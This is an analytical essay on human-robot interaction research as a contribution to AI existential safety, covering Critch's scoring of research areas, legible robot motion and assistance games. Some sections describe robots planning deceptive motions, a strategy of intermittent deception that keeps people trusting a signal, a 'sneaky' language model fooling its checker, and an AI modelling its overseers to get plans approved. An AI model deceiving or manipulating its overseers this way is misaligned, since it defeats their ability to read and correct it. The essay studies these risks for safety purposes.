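# Human-robot interaction research as a contribution to AI existential safety

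## Critch's case for human-robot interaction research

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and autonomous machines act together. The machines are usually physical robots, such as factory arms, assistive devices and cars that share the road with human drivers. Researchers design a machine's behaviour around the person as well as the task, so they have to work out what the person wants, what the person expects the machine to do next, and when the machine should give way.

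Suppose someone asks a household robot to clean up a room where a house of cards stands on the table. A robot whose only goal is clear surfaces will knock the cards down, while a human cleaner would guess, without being told, that somebody had taken trouble over them and leave them alone. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses this example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) to explain how she came to the subject. She recalls worrying about how a robot could know that "clean up" did not include the cards.

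Roboticists write a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, which the robot tries to maximise. Dragan says the field used to pretend that this rule "falls from the sky", already correct. In the room with the cards, the rule that matters is in the owner's head, and the robot can observe only what the owner does and says. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it.

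Working backwards takes an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The standard one is the noisily rational human, who usually picks the better action and sometimes slips:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(a')}}$$

The symbol $\theta$ is the person's reward function, $Q_\theta(a)$ is the value of action $a$ under that reward function, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting the mug and wanting the glass, and assumes that reaching for the right object is worth 1 to the owner and reaching for the wrong one is worth 0. If the owner reaches for the mug, the robot should assign a probability of about 73% to the owner wanting it when $\beta = 1$, and over 99% for the same reach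 when $\beta = 5$. Dragan (2023), in *Optimized Misalignment*, calls this model of people "completely wrong", though sometimes useful.

### What Critch scored

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, Andrew Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), asked which areas of AI research help humanity to survive AI. Critch (2020) distinguishes AI existential safety from AI safety and AI alignment. In his usage, AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including a self-driving car's collision. AI existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. AI alignment means getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants.

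Critch is most concerned with the gap between alignment and existential safety. Alignment research mostly studies one human and one AI system, a setting he calls single/single. The real world will have many of each (multi/multi), and a system that serves its owner perfectly can still increase the danger to everyone else. About half of Critch's motivation for writing was the worry that progress in the single/single setting is not enough.

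Critch formed these views largely over two years of work on a longer report, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES. They wrote it mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject. CHAI announced its publication in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), describing it as a report on how twenty-nine research directions bear on existential risk. ARCHES also introduces "prepotence", a property weaker than superintelligence that would probably arrive earlier and would be enough to threaten human existence.

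In the 2020 post, Critch scores ten existing areas on helpfulness to existential safety, educational value, and neglect at three dates. Each setting in the table describes the simplest case to which the area applies, with the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second.

| Area | Setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning readable) | single/single | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
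| Accountability (holding people and firms to account for a system's effects) | multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | single/single | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of what an agent is) | zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
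| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Preference learning | single/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |

All scores are out of 10, and Critch calls them "entirely subjective". HRI ties with fairness for fourth place in helpfulness, and with computational social choice for second place in educational value, behind agent foundations. Educational value measures what a researcher who already cares about existential safety would learn from the area. Neglect measures technical progress against need, regardless of how much attention the area gets.

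Critch found it hard to score HRI's neglect, and he offers 4, 3 and 2 as alternatives to his scores of 5, 4 and 3. The lower scores suit researchers who hope to shape a small field from the start, because HRI is already established. The higher scores reflect his wish that the whole field of AI would turn towards HRI, and by that standard HRI is still very neglected.

### The argument, premise by premise

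Critch justifies the helpfulness score by arguing that work on HRI forces AI researchers to think more often about real people, with their "desires, values, and vulnerabilities". He concludes that the world would be better off if most researchers in AI and machine learning moved into HRI. He thinks this shift has a real chance of happening, above 1% if about 100 more researchers make it their goal, and that it could happen in 20 to 30 years, perhaps with a push from industry.

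Both steps concern the habits of researchers. The argument would hold even if HRI never produced a usable result, as long as the work kept researchers thinking about people. That is an odd basis for a helpfulness score, because Critch defines helpfulness by the services that research is likely to provide and whether those services help. The argument also doesn't rely on what he calls the main way for technical research to help, which is to anticipate "governance demands". These are social and political pressures on companies, such as the demand that AI should be fair or should not lead to human extinction. Researchers who show in advance that companies can meet such a demand make it easier to turn the demand into law. Critch explicitly ties fairness and interpretability to this mechanism, but never HRI.

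Critch's claim about habits is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it, and an example in his own post complicates it. Advertising researchers routinely think about human desires and vulnerabilities, yet Critch names advertising as one of the likeliest uses of preference learning, which he rates at 1. Thinking about people evidently has to be of the right kind. Critch would need to argue separately that HRI encourages that kind. It may well do so, since its researchers watch people deal with machines that can get in their way or injure them.

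It is also unclear how much the extra 100 researchers would add, because Critch does not estimate the chance of a pivot without them. Even if they accounted for the whole 1% chance, each would contribute on average one chance in ten thousand, which is worthwhile only if the pivot would do enormous good.

Critch concedes that some HRI research aims to deceive people, such as work on robot motion that misleads an observer about the robot's goal, and he thinks this research can weaken a society's norms of honesty. He discounts the danger because readers of his blog post would be unlikely to take part. This reasoning is fair as advice to those readers, but it doesn't apply to the pivot, in which most of the AI profession would move into HRI without being selected for their scruples.

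The argument for the educational score is separate, and I think it logically supports its conclusion better.

A robot moves through a continuous space with many dimensions, because every joint has an angle and a speed, and all of them change at once. A person beside it cannot consciously track all this. Critch thinks humanity will be in the same position with its AI technology, unable to grasp the full range of states the technology is changing and actions it is taking. He says many AI researchers outside robotics are mostly blind to this difficulty, while HRI researchers face it daily in their work with real people.

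In another context, Critch raises an objection that also applies to this analogy. He accepts alignment as a useful metaphor for fitting AI's global effects to human existence, but objects that it leaves out the interactions between many agents, where he expects the hardest risks. Comparing humanity to one person facing one robot has the same problem, because people disagree about what they want the machine to do. The comparison still works for training a researcher's intuition, which is all that the educational score requires.

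### Whether the objection to preference learning reaches HRI

Critch gives preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, a score of 1 out of 10. He argues that it will most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to sell them products or get them to click on advertisements. He extends this criticism to alignment in general, arguing that progress brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves society less time to negotiate treaties about them.

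Now compare the nine works that he lists as exemplars of HRI:

- Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), *Shared autonomy via hindsight optimization*
- Jain, Sharma, Joachims and colleagues (2015), *Learning preferences for manipulation tasks from online coactive feedback*
- Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and colleagues (2016), *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*
- Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and colleagues (2017), *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions*
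- Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), *Should robots be obedient?*
- Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), *Where do you think you're going?*
- Milli and Dragan (2019), *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*
- Fisac, Bronstein, Stefansson and colleagues (2019), *Hierarchical game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles*
- Fisac, Gates, Hamrick and colleagues (2020), *Pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment*

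Of the nine works, one has "learning preferences" in its title and another has "value alignment". Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a robot helps a person while learning that person's reward function. Dragan is an author of seven of the nine works and of three of the six that Critch lists under preference learning. Much of the work listed under the two areas, which score 6 and 1, therefore comes from a single laboratory.

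The objection does apply to HRI's results. Predicting human drivers well lets a company sell its self-driving car sooner, and Dragan spent one day a week for six years at Waymo, the self-driving company. Critch even counts on industrial incentives to help the pivot, although elsewhere in the post he treats such incentives as a reason to expect that an area will manage without extra help. The objection does not undermine the argument from habits. He could consistently say that both fields speed up products and that only HRI improves the people who work in it, but then the score of 6 would not depend on CIRL or any other technique on the list.

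HRI's single/single label is a smaller problem. Critch expects most existential risk to come from the complexity of systems with many agents, and he says that more socially complex areas tend, roughly, to address more important problems. But interpretability has the same label and scores 8, because it could help AI-reliant institutions understand and trust one another. A single/single field can score well if its results carry over to larger settings. Critch explains how interpretability's results could do this, but for HRI he offers only the researchers' habits and the analogy with humanity.

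### The replies to Critch's framework

The comments under Critch's post concern the wider framework, and none dispute the HRI score. They are still relevant to the score because they bear on whether better techniques for learning what people want can reduce existential risk at all.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and first author of one of the preference-learning papers on Critch's list, questioned Critch's view of how companies decide when to release a system. If they wait for a fixed level of reliability, reliability research only brings the release forward. Christiano suggested that they might instead weigh several qualities together, for instance releasing once reliability and speed add up to some threshold. Better reliability research would then lead to a more reliable but somewhat slower system at release. Critch replied in about 2021 that reliability dominates such decisions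 so strongly that he treats it as the only factor. Neither offered data on how companies decide, although much of the low score for robustness depends on the answer.

Christiano also defended alignment as a direct route to safety. Very competent AI systems might try to do things that no one wants, and developers are less likely to build such systems if they can control what their systems try to do. In a multi/multi world, he expected firms and governments to use aligned AI much as they use employees, and AI representatives to take part in markets and democracies. He asked which remaining risks technical research could address.

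Critch answered that strengthening everyone's individual agency does not make society healthier and may hasten a destructive outcome. In his view, an AI system has to fit into society as well as serve its user, which means having a structure that is transparent, "legibly beneficial, and legibly fair". Without that, he argued, people will fight over what the system is doing and whom it favours. He attributed the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than a system's misalignment with its users or creators. This reply is closer to HRI's technical concerns than anything in his original case for the field. HRI researchers also work on making a machine's intentions readable, although usually to one observer at a time.

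Daniel Filan argued that many demands for governance are unjust or ineffective, giving the example of industries that capture their regulators and use the rules against new competitors. Critch disagreed with parts of this analysis, defending Europe's data protection law as a valuable first step, but accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Filan also argued that alignment is necessary, though not sufficient, for existential safety, because people will want to build powerful systems and those systems need to behave as planned.

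The commenter Nisan and Rohin Shah, a researcher who had worked in Dragan's laboratory, tried to show that alignment research has value within Critch's own framework. Nisan suggested that better alignment techniques could legitimize the basic demand that companies not release products that do what no one wants. Nisan also suggested that a system that reliably does what one person wants might be used to build systems that help several people reach agreements. Shah observed that most governance demands will be vague, such as a demand for fairness. Someone then has to work out which behaviour meets the demand and train a system to behave that way, and techniques close to preference learning do this. His example was a language system that almost never deceives people into thinking it is human. Critch did not reply to either of them in the thread.

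Shah's argument seems the strongest of these on Critch's own terms, because it doesn't depend on a particular view of how companies schedule releases. It would also strengthen the case for HRI. If governments will need methods for turning a vague human demand into machine behaviour, then CIRL and related methods help meet that need, and the field's helpfulness no longer depends on how the work affects the researchers who do it. However, accepting this argument would mean that preference learning deserves a score far above 1.

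### People who moved between the fields

The pivot that Critch hoped for is difficult to check six years later, partly because he gave no count of HRI researchers in 2020 and no level at which the pivot would have begun. Companies want robots that work among people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page, for example, advertises models that can coordinate with humans. But demand for such products is weak evidence of where researchers have gone. It is easy to document researchers moving from HRI into alignment.

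Dragan is the clearest case. In December 2023 she announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said she had worked on alignment for eight years, "initially through robotics because robots needed to be aligned", and that two former students in the audience, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fisac, now ran their own alignment groups. Both are first authors of papers on Critch's HRI list. Shah also moved to Google DeepMind, and by July 2026 he was reporting on behalf of its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk.

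Some of this is relabeling. An earlier biography, L4DC's *Anca Dragan*, describes her laboratory's work as algorithms for human-robot interaction, without mentioning alignment. A later one, Underline's *Anca Dragan*, adds language models and recommender systems and describes alignment as a core problem for the laboratory since it began. Dragan's own talks partly support the later version. In *What to optimize for*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, she traced the question of what a machine should optimize from her doctoral work on robot arms to Google's Gemini models.

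Dragan's history is also a small test of the claim that HRI changes how researchers think. She says that she first came to think about human goals during her doctorate, when she built a robot that watched her move and tried to infer which object she wanted it to pick up. She became alarmed later, when she watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and saw how fast machines were improving at pursuing whatever goal they had. So she came to the question through HRI, but it became urgent to her because of progress elsewhere in AI. In an undated statement, Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, she is highly sceptical that general AI will come soon, yet warns that the side effects of capable, narrow tools could be catastrophic for society.

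This gives Critch's premise some support, but Dragan's group is unusual. Dragan is also a co-principal investigator at CHAI, so students who already worried about advanced AI had good reason to seek out her group. An ordinary machine-learning researcher who switched to robotics might learn to build better robots without becoming more concerned for humanity.

The ideas these people brought with them also raise a problem for Critch's scores. Dragan says that in 2015 and 2016 her student Dorsa Sadigh was asking people which of two robot behaviours they preferred and learning a reward function from their answers, an approach that "later, became known as RLHF". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. If Dragan is right about this lineage, one of HRI's most widely used contributions to modern AI is a form of preference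 learning, the area Critch scored lowest for helpfulness.

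## Legible and predictable behaviour

A robot can learn what its owner wants and still leave the owner unsure what it will do next. Two people clearing a table together watch each other, so when one reaches for the bottle, the other goes for the plate. A robot arm that helps has to move so that its partner can tell what it is reaching for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that this takes more than moving as people expect, because legibility and predictability, which roboticists often treated as one property, can conflict.

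Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal expects. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently from the movement. Handwriting can be predictable without being legible, since friends may expect someone's diary to be a hurried scrawl and still be unable to read it. A robot's motion has both properties when only one goal could explain what it is doing. When two objects stand close together, the direct route to one of them may be predictable but not legible, because the robot's hand at first heads towards both.

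### The formulas and a worked example

Both properties depend on a cost $C$, which represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the predictability of a path $\xi$ as

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]}$$

Each extra unit of cost therefore divides the score by about 2.7. For legibility, they model an observer who has watched the robot move from its start $S$ to its current position $Q$, and who gives each candidate goal $G$ the probability

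$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, $P(G)$ is the goal's probability before the robot moves, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the motion so far with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes improbable when the robot's motion would be a wasteful way to reach it. This is the same noisily rational model as before, but here a person uses it to infer a robot's goal.

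The legibility of the whole path is the observer's probability for the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the motion:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ shrinks as time passes (the time remaining is one choice), so early clarity counts for more.

Suppose cost is path length and a robot starts at (0,0). Its true goal B is at (3,4), and another object A, equally likely at the outset to be the goal, is at (-3,4). The robot can go straight to B, or first step sideways to (1,0) and then go straight to B.

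| | Straight path | Sideways step first |
|---|---|---|
| Position after one unit of travel | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Distance left to B | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| Distance left to A | 4.82 | 5.66 |
| Observer's probability for B | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Total path length to B | 5.00 | 5.47 |

Both objects are five units from the start, so only the difference between the remaining distances to them matters. The sideways step increases that difference from 0.82 to 1.18 but lowers the predictability score by about 38%. After three units of travel, the straight path gives B a probability of 0.96 and the detour gives 0.95, so the detour is worth taking only if the observer needs to know the goal early.

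In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) optimised robots' paths for legibility, and the robots exaggerated their movements without being programmed to. With two goals and a cost function that penalises speed, the optimiser keeps widening the path indefinitely. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the path's cost, and they call this limit a trust region.

### Tests with observers

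Dragan and Srinivasa report in full a test of whether the two properties conflict in practice. The 432 participants, recruited online, watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot named HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some drew the path they expected before watching, then rated how well the video matched it from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score combining speed with correctness, the exaggerated path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing. The conflict was real but modest, with the choice of path explaining only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

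To test the trust region, the researchers made seven paths for the dot, from the direct one to a very wide swing, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall at the largest cap, 320, but most people who saw the widest swings answered near the beginning, so the score missed any confusion in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then guessed which object the dot was heading for. They were more confident and more often right at a cap of 40 than with either the direct path or the widest swing. People who saw the widest swing were also more willing to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

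Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested legible motion in a shared task instead of on video. Eighteen people worked beside a real robot arm. The arm reached for a cup, and the participant had to work out which one to fetch the matching ingredients. Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Total task time did not fall significantly, partly because some people who had guessed early looked back to check. Twelve participants preferred the legible robot, but its ratings for trust and safety were not significantly higher.

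Later work casts doubt on exaggeration as a general way to make motion legible. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of generating arm motion and found that their relative merits depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) summarises this result as showing that straight motions can express intent as well as exaggerated ones do, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

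In Kebüde and colleagues' own experiment, exaggeration by itself made a simulated arm's reaching less legible. Thirty people watched 96 videos of the arm and stopped each one when they were sure of the target. The score was the fraction of the video they needed, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. Ordinary reaching scored 0.53, exaggeration alone 0.63, and slower motion combined with a different grip 0.46. Fourteen people asked to make their own reaching as clear as possible also tended to slow down and change grip, and few exaggerated noticeably.

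Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the flat video and single viewpoint made exaggeration less effective. Viewpoint probably matters, since Dragan's thesis describes a sideways swing that is clear from across the table but much less clear from beside the robot. But the 2013 participants also watched videos, so the use of video cannot be the whole explanation.

### The safety argument and its premises

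The safety argument for legibility is that people who can tell early what a machine is about to do have time to stop it. Roboticists mostly make the more modest argument that legibility makes collaboration smoother. Critch wants powerful AI systems to be "legibly beneficial", but the safety argument applies to them only if observers have the right model of the machine, there are few goals it could plausibly have, and it shows its real goal.

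The experiment with HERB shows that a robot's model of its observer can be wrong. Participants did not expect the path that the formula scored as predictable any more than the exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Each had a different cost function in mind, and a robot that plans with the wrong one will mislead the observer.

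A household robot can become more predictable by learning from its owner's demonstrations or by letting the owner get used to it. Both are much harder for a system whose methods people don't understand, because its efficient route to one goal may look to them like a route to another. Designers could also use signals that depend less on an observer's idea of efficient movement. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares body motion with lights, text and audio as signals of intent.

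The number of goals matters because a robot exaggerates its motion by moving away from the alternatives. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a swing to either side suggests a neighbour. The formula also needs a complete list of goals. It divides all the probability among the listed goals, so an omitted goal gets none, however well it explains the behaviour. This is tolerable when a robot is reaching for objects on a table, but it is a serious problem for an AI agent that can write code, send messages and spend money, because the goal its overseers most need to notice may be one they never considered.

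Even a short list can contain the wrong goals. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people repeatedly passed a wheeled robot in a hallway two metres wide. One controller made the robot's destination clear, although a pedestrian already knows that the robot is going to the other end of the hallway. Others made clear on which side it would pass. People walked less smoothly with the destination controller and rated its competence 4.62 out of 9. The two controllers that adapted the passing side to the person scored 5.66 and 5.75, and a controller with no legibility term scored 5.05.

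In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians move smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this. In the first study, however, participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between the five controllers. Smoother walking may therefore result as much from the robot getting out of the way as from people understanding it.

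A machine's behaviour can also reveal that its goal is mistaken, which should make the mistake easier to catch. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that people steer with a controller while the robot guesses the target and helps. Their robot favours movements that would be much more probable if the user wanted the guessed target than if they wanted the nearest rival. In a simulation, 20 participants correctly named the robot's guess in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance and 96% with moderately legible assistance. With a real arm and 15 participants, legible assistance reduced steering effort by 27% but made the task 12% longer.

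These results support the idea that a person can infer a machine's belief from its motion. However, Liu and colleagues used only two targets and did not directly test cases where the robot is confidently wrong, which matter most for safety. They warn that in such cases assertive help could make the error harder to ignore. That might prompt a correction, or the user might have to fight the arm.

### Deceptive motion and influence over drivers

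Nothing in the formulas makes a robot show its real goal. In the worked example, a first step to (-1,0) instead of (1,0) lowers the observer's probability for B to 0.23, although B is still where the robot will end up. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, turned this into a planning method by minimising the quantity that legible motion maximises:

$$\min_{\xi} \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, dt$$

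With two goals, the robot exaggerates its movement towards the decoy, then turns late. In an online test with usable data from 234 participants, this path misled people far more often than a straight one. Near the end, after the turn had begun, 65% identified the right goal. The method also worked on video of HERB's seven-joint arm.

Twelve people then played a game in person, trying to grab the bottle that the robot was reaching for. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. Their trust in it fell significantly, but only seven thought the deception was intentional. Two attributed it to a programmer, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. People may therefore mistake a robot's deception for a mechanical limitation.

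In a more troubling experiment on repeated deception, 51 people played six rounds in which they guessed a moving dot's goal when it was halfway along its path. When the dot feigned a different goal in every round, it fooled everyone in the first round and steadily fewer people later, because they learned to bet against it. The most deceptive strategy overall was to feign in the first round and then choose at random between feigning and moving legibly, because the legible rounds kept people believing the signal. A record of legible behaviour is therefore weak evidence of honesty in a system that could gain from an occasional lie.

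This is the kind of research that Critch worried could weaken norms of honesty. Dragan and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a robot able to calculate how deceptive a motion is can also avoid deceiving people by accident. Deceiving people and avoiding accidental deception require similar techniques, and the techniques are becoming more similar. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a motion generator with adjustable legibility, so the same system can produce ambiguous or very clear movements. They tested it only on simulated reaching tasks, without human participants.

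A machine can also use its model of people to change what they do. Self-driving cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way, which makes the cars timid and hard to read. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car plan around the driver's reaction as well. They treat the driver as someone who chooses the best response $u_H$ to the car's action $u_R$ in traffic situation $x$, and the car chooses its action with that response in mind:

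$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

$R_R$ and $R_H$ are the reward functions of the car and the driver. The researchers' poster shows a car merging ahead of a person because it predicts that the person will brake. At a four-way stop, the car backs up slightly because it predicts that the person will go first. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the aim as steering people towards safer outcomes, and compares the method to how human drivers nudge into a lane.

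Backing up gives the other driver useful information and leaves the choice open, while merging ahead leaves little choice except to brake. The equation does not distinguish between these actions because it treats the driver's response as a means to a higher $R_R$. Whether the car informs other drivers or forces them to give way therefore depends on how much weight its designers give to those drivers' interests. The same would apply to an AI system that predicted how its overseers would respond to a report, since better models of people would help it both to explain its plans and to get them approved.

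### Language-model outputs and interpretability

The formalism applies to language as well as movement. Dragan and Srinivasa note that Stefanie Tellex and colleagues used the same mathematics in 2014 to generate requests in ordinary language. The robot looks for wording that would lead a listener to the intended meaning, much as an arm's planner looks for a path that would lead an observer to the intended object.

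Researchers working on large language models use "legible" somewhat differently, to describe output that a reader can easily check for correctness. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get mathematics problems right can make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a model against a smaller one that checked its work. The larger model learned to write solutions that the checker would accept, producing correct ones in a helpful role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. As the model's training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

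So legible text is two-sided in the same way as legible motion. The researchers could reward the helpful role for being right as well as convincing because the mathematics problems had known answers. Nobody has comparable answers about what an advanced system is ultimately trying to achieve.

Interpretability research addresses this problem by examining a system's internals, such as the activity inside a neural network, whereas legibility concerns what an observer can conclude from behaviour alone. A robot's movements can be legible or ambiguous regardless of how well anyone understands its internals. In the repeated-deception experiment, people watching the dot's first feint could not tell it from an honest move, but an engineer could have read the true goal in the planner's code. A trained neural network's goal is not written in its code, so an overseer who suspects a feint would need interpretability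 tools good enough to find the goal inside the network.

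## Assistance games and models of the human

In an assistance game, a robot has to help a person before it knows for certain what the person's goal is. This reverses the roles in the experiments on legible motion, where a person had to work out the robot's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this kind of game as a formal definition of value alignment, and researchers now use "assistance game" and "CIRL" interchangeably.

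### The parts of the game

Suppose two players are building a house out of blocks, and only one of them has seen the plan. The game has six parts:

- a set of states $S$, covering where the blocks and the players are
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot
- a transition rule $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after the players act
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals (here, house plans), of which the human knows the true one, $\theta$, and the robot does not
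- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive
- starting probabilities $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which give the robot its prior belief about the goal

Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$, while the robot's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on what has happened so far. The best pair of policies maximises

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

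where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In ordinary IRL, the robot only watches, and it assumes that the person is an expert working alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies these as two hidden assumptions that CIRL drops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best behaviour for someone working alone can be the wrong behaviour in a CIRL game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that people have reason to act informatively in CIRL because this gets them a more helpful robot. A pedagogic human acts partly to teach the goal, and a pragmatic robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

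In RLHF, by contrast, the person stands outside the task and rates the system's outputs. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can reward deception, because a misleading output can fool the raters. The paper also argues that RLHF gives the system little reason to ask a clarifying question, because raters judge one response at a time and the benefit of a question comes later. In the mathematical model of an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so a robot gains nothing by making a failure look like success. But developers who train a real system still have to compute the reward somehow, and the system may learn to exploit their errors.

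Assistance games are also very hard to solve. Because the robot cannot see the goal, it has to plan for what the human might do next, how that would change its belief about the goal, and what it should do then. What an action reveals about the goal also depends on what the human would have done with a different one. Even if each player moves only once, a game with ten goals and five actions per player has about 30 billion pairs of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a standard one in planning under uncertainty, and the 2018 work cut its complexity by an exponential factor, but solving it generally still takes too long for a robot to do while it works.

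### One block and two possible shapes

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games in which the robot can skip most of this planning. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the pair one point, and each wrong block loses them one.

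The human puts a block at the side, which fits both shapes. A robot that treats the human as working alone reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape was $b$, its new belief is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A prior of 0.2 therefore rises only to 0.33. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the human had put the first block on top instead, the wide shape would have been impossible. So when the prior is below one third, a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it. The formula assumes a human who never makes mistakes, so acting more carefully doesn't help.

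A pragmatic robot takes a longer route. It first imagines a naive robot that reasons as above and usually, though not always, chooses the better reply. It then works out which block a human would place if the human understood that naive robot. With a prior of 0.2 and a naive robot whose reliability $\beta$ is 1, the human's expected scores are:

| Human's block | If the human wants the wide shape | If the human wants the tall shape |
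|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | -0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because that makes the naive robot certain the shape is tall. A block at the side is therefore evidence for the wide shape. As the human's choices become perfectly reliable, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape after seeing a block at the side approaches 1, whatever its prior.

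But people are not perfectly reliable. If the human's own $\beta$ is 5, the same formulas raise the robot's belief from 0.2 to 0.71. If $\beta$ is 1, the belief reaches only 0.31, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their result for what they call action-separable games, in which the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal never overlap with those for another. In these games, the human can signal the goal and the two players still achieve as much as they would if both were fully informed. The computation needed to find the solution grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, which is 250 combinations in the earlier example instead of 30 billion. Many tasks will not be action-separable, because one action will be the best signal for several goals. The researchers checked the method by calculation on the block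 game, without human participants.

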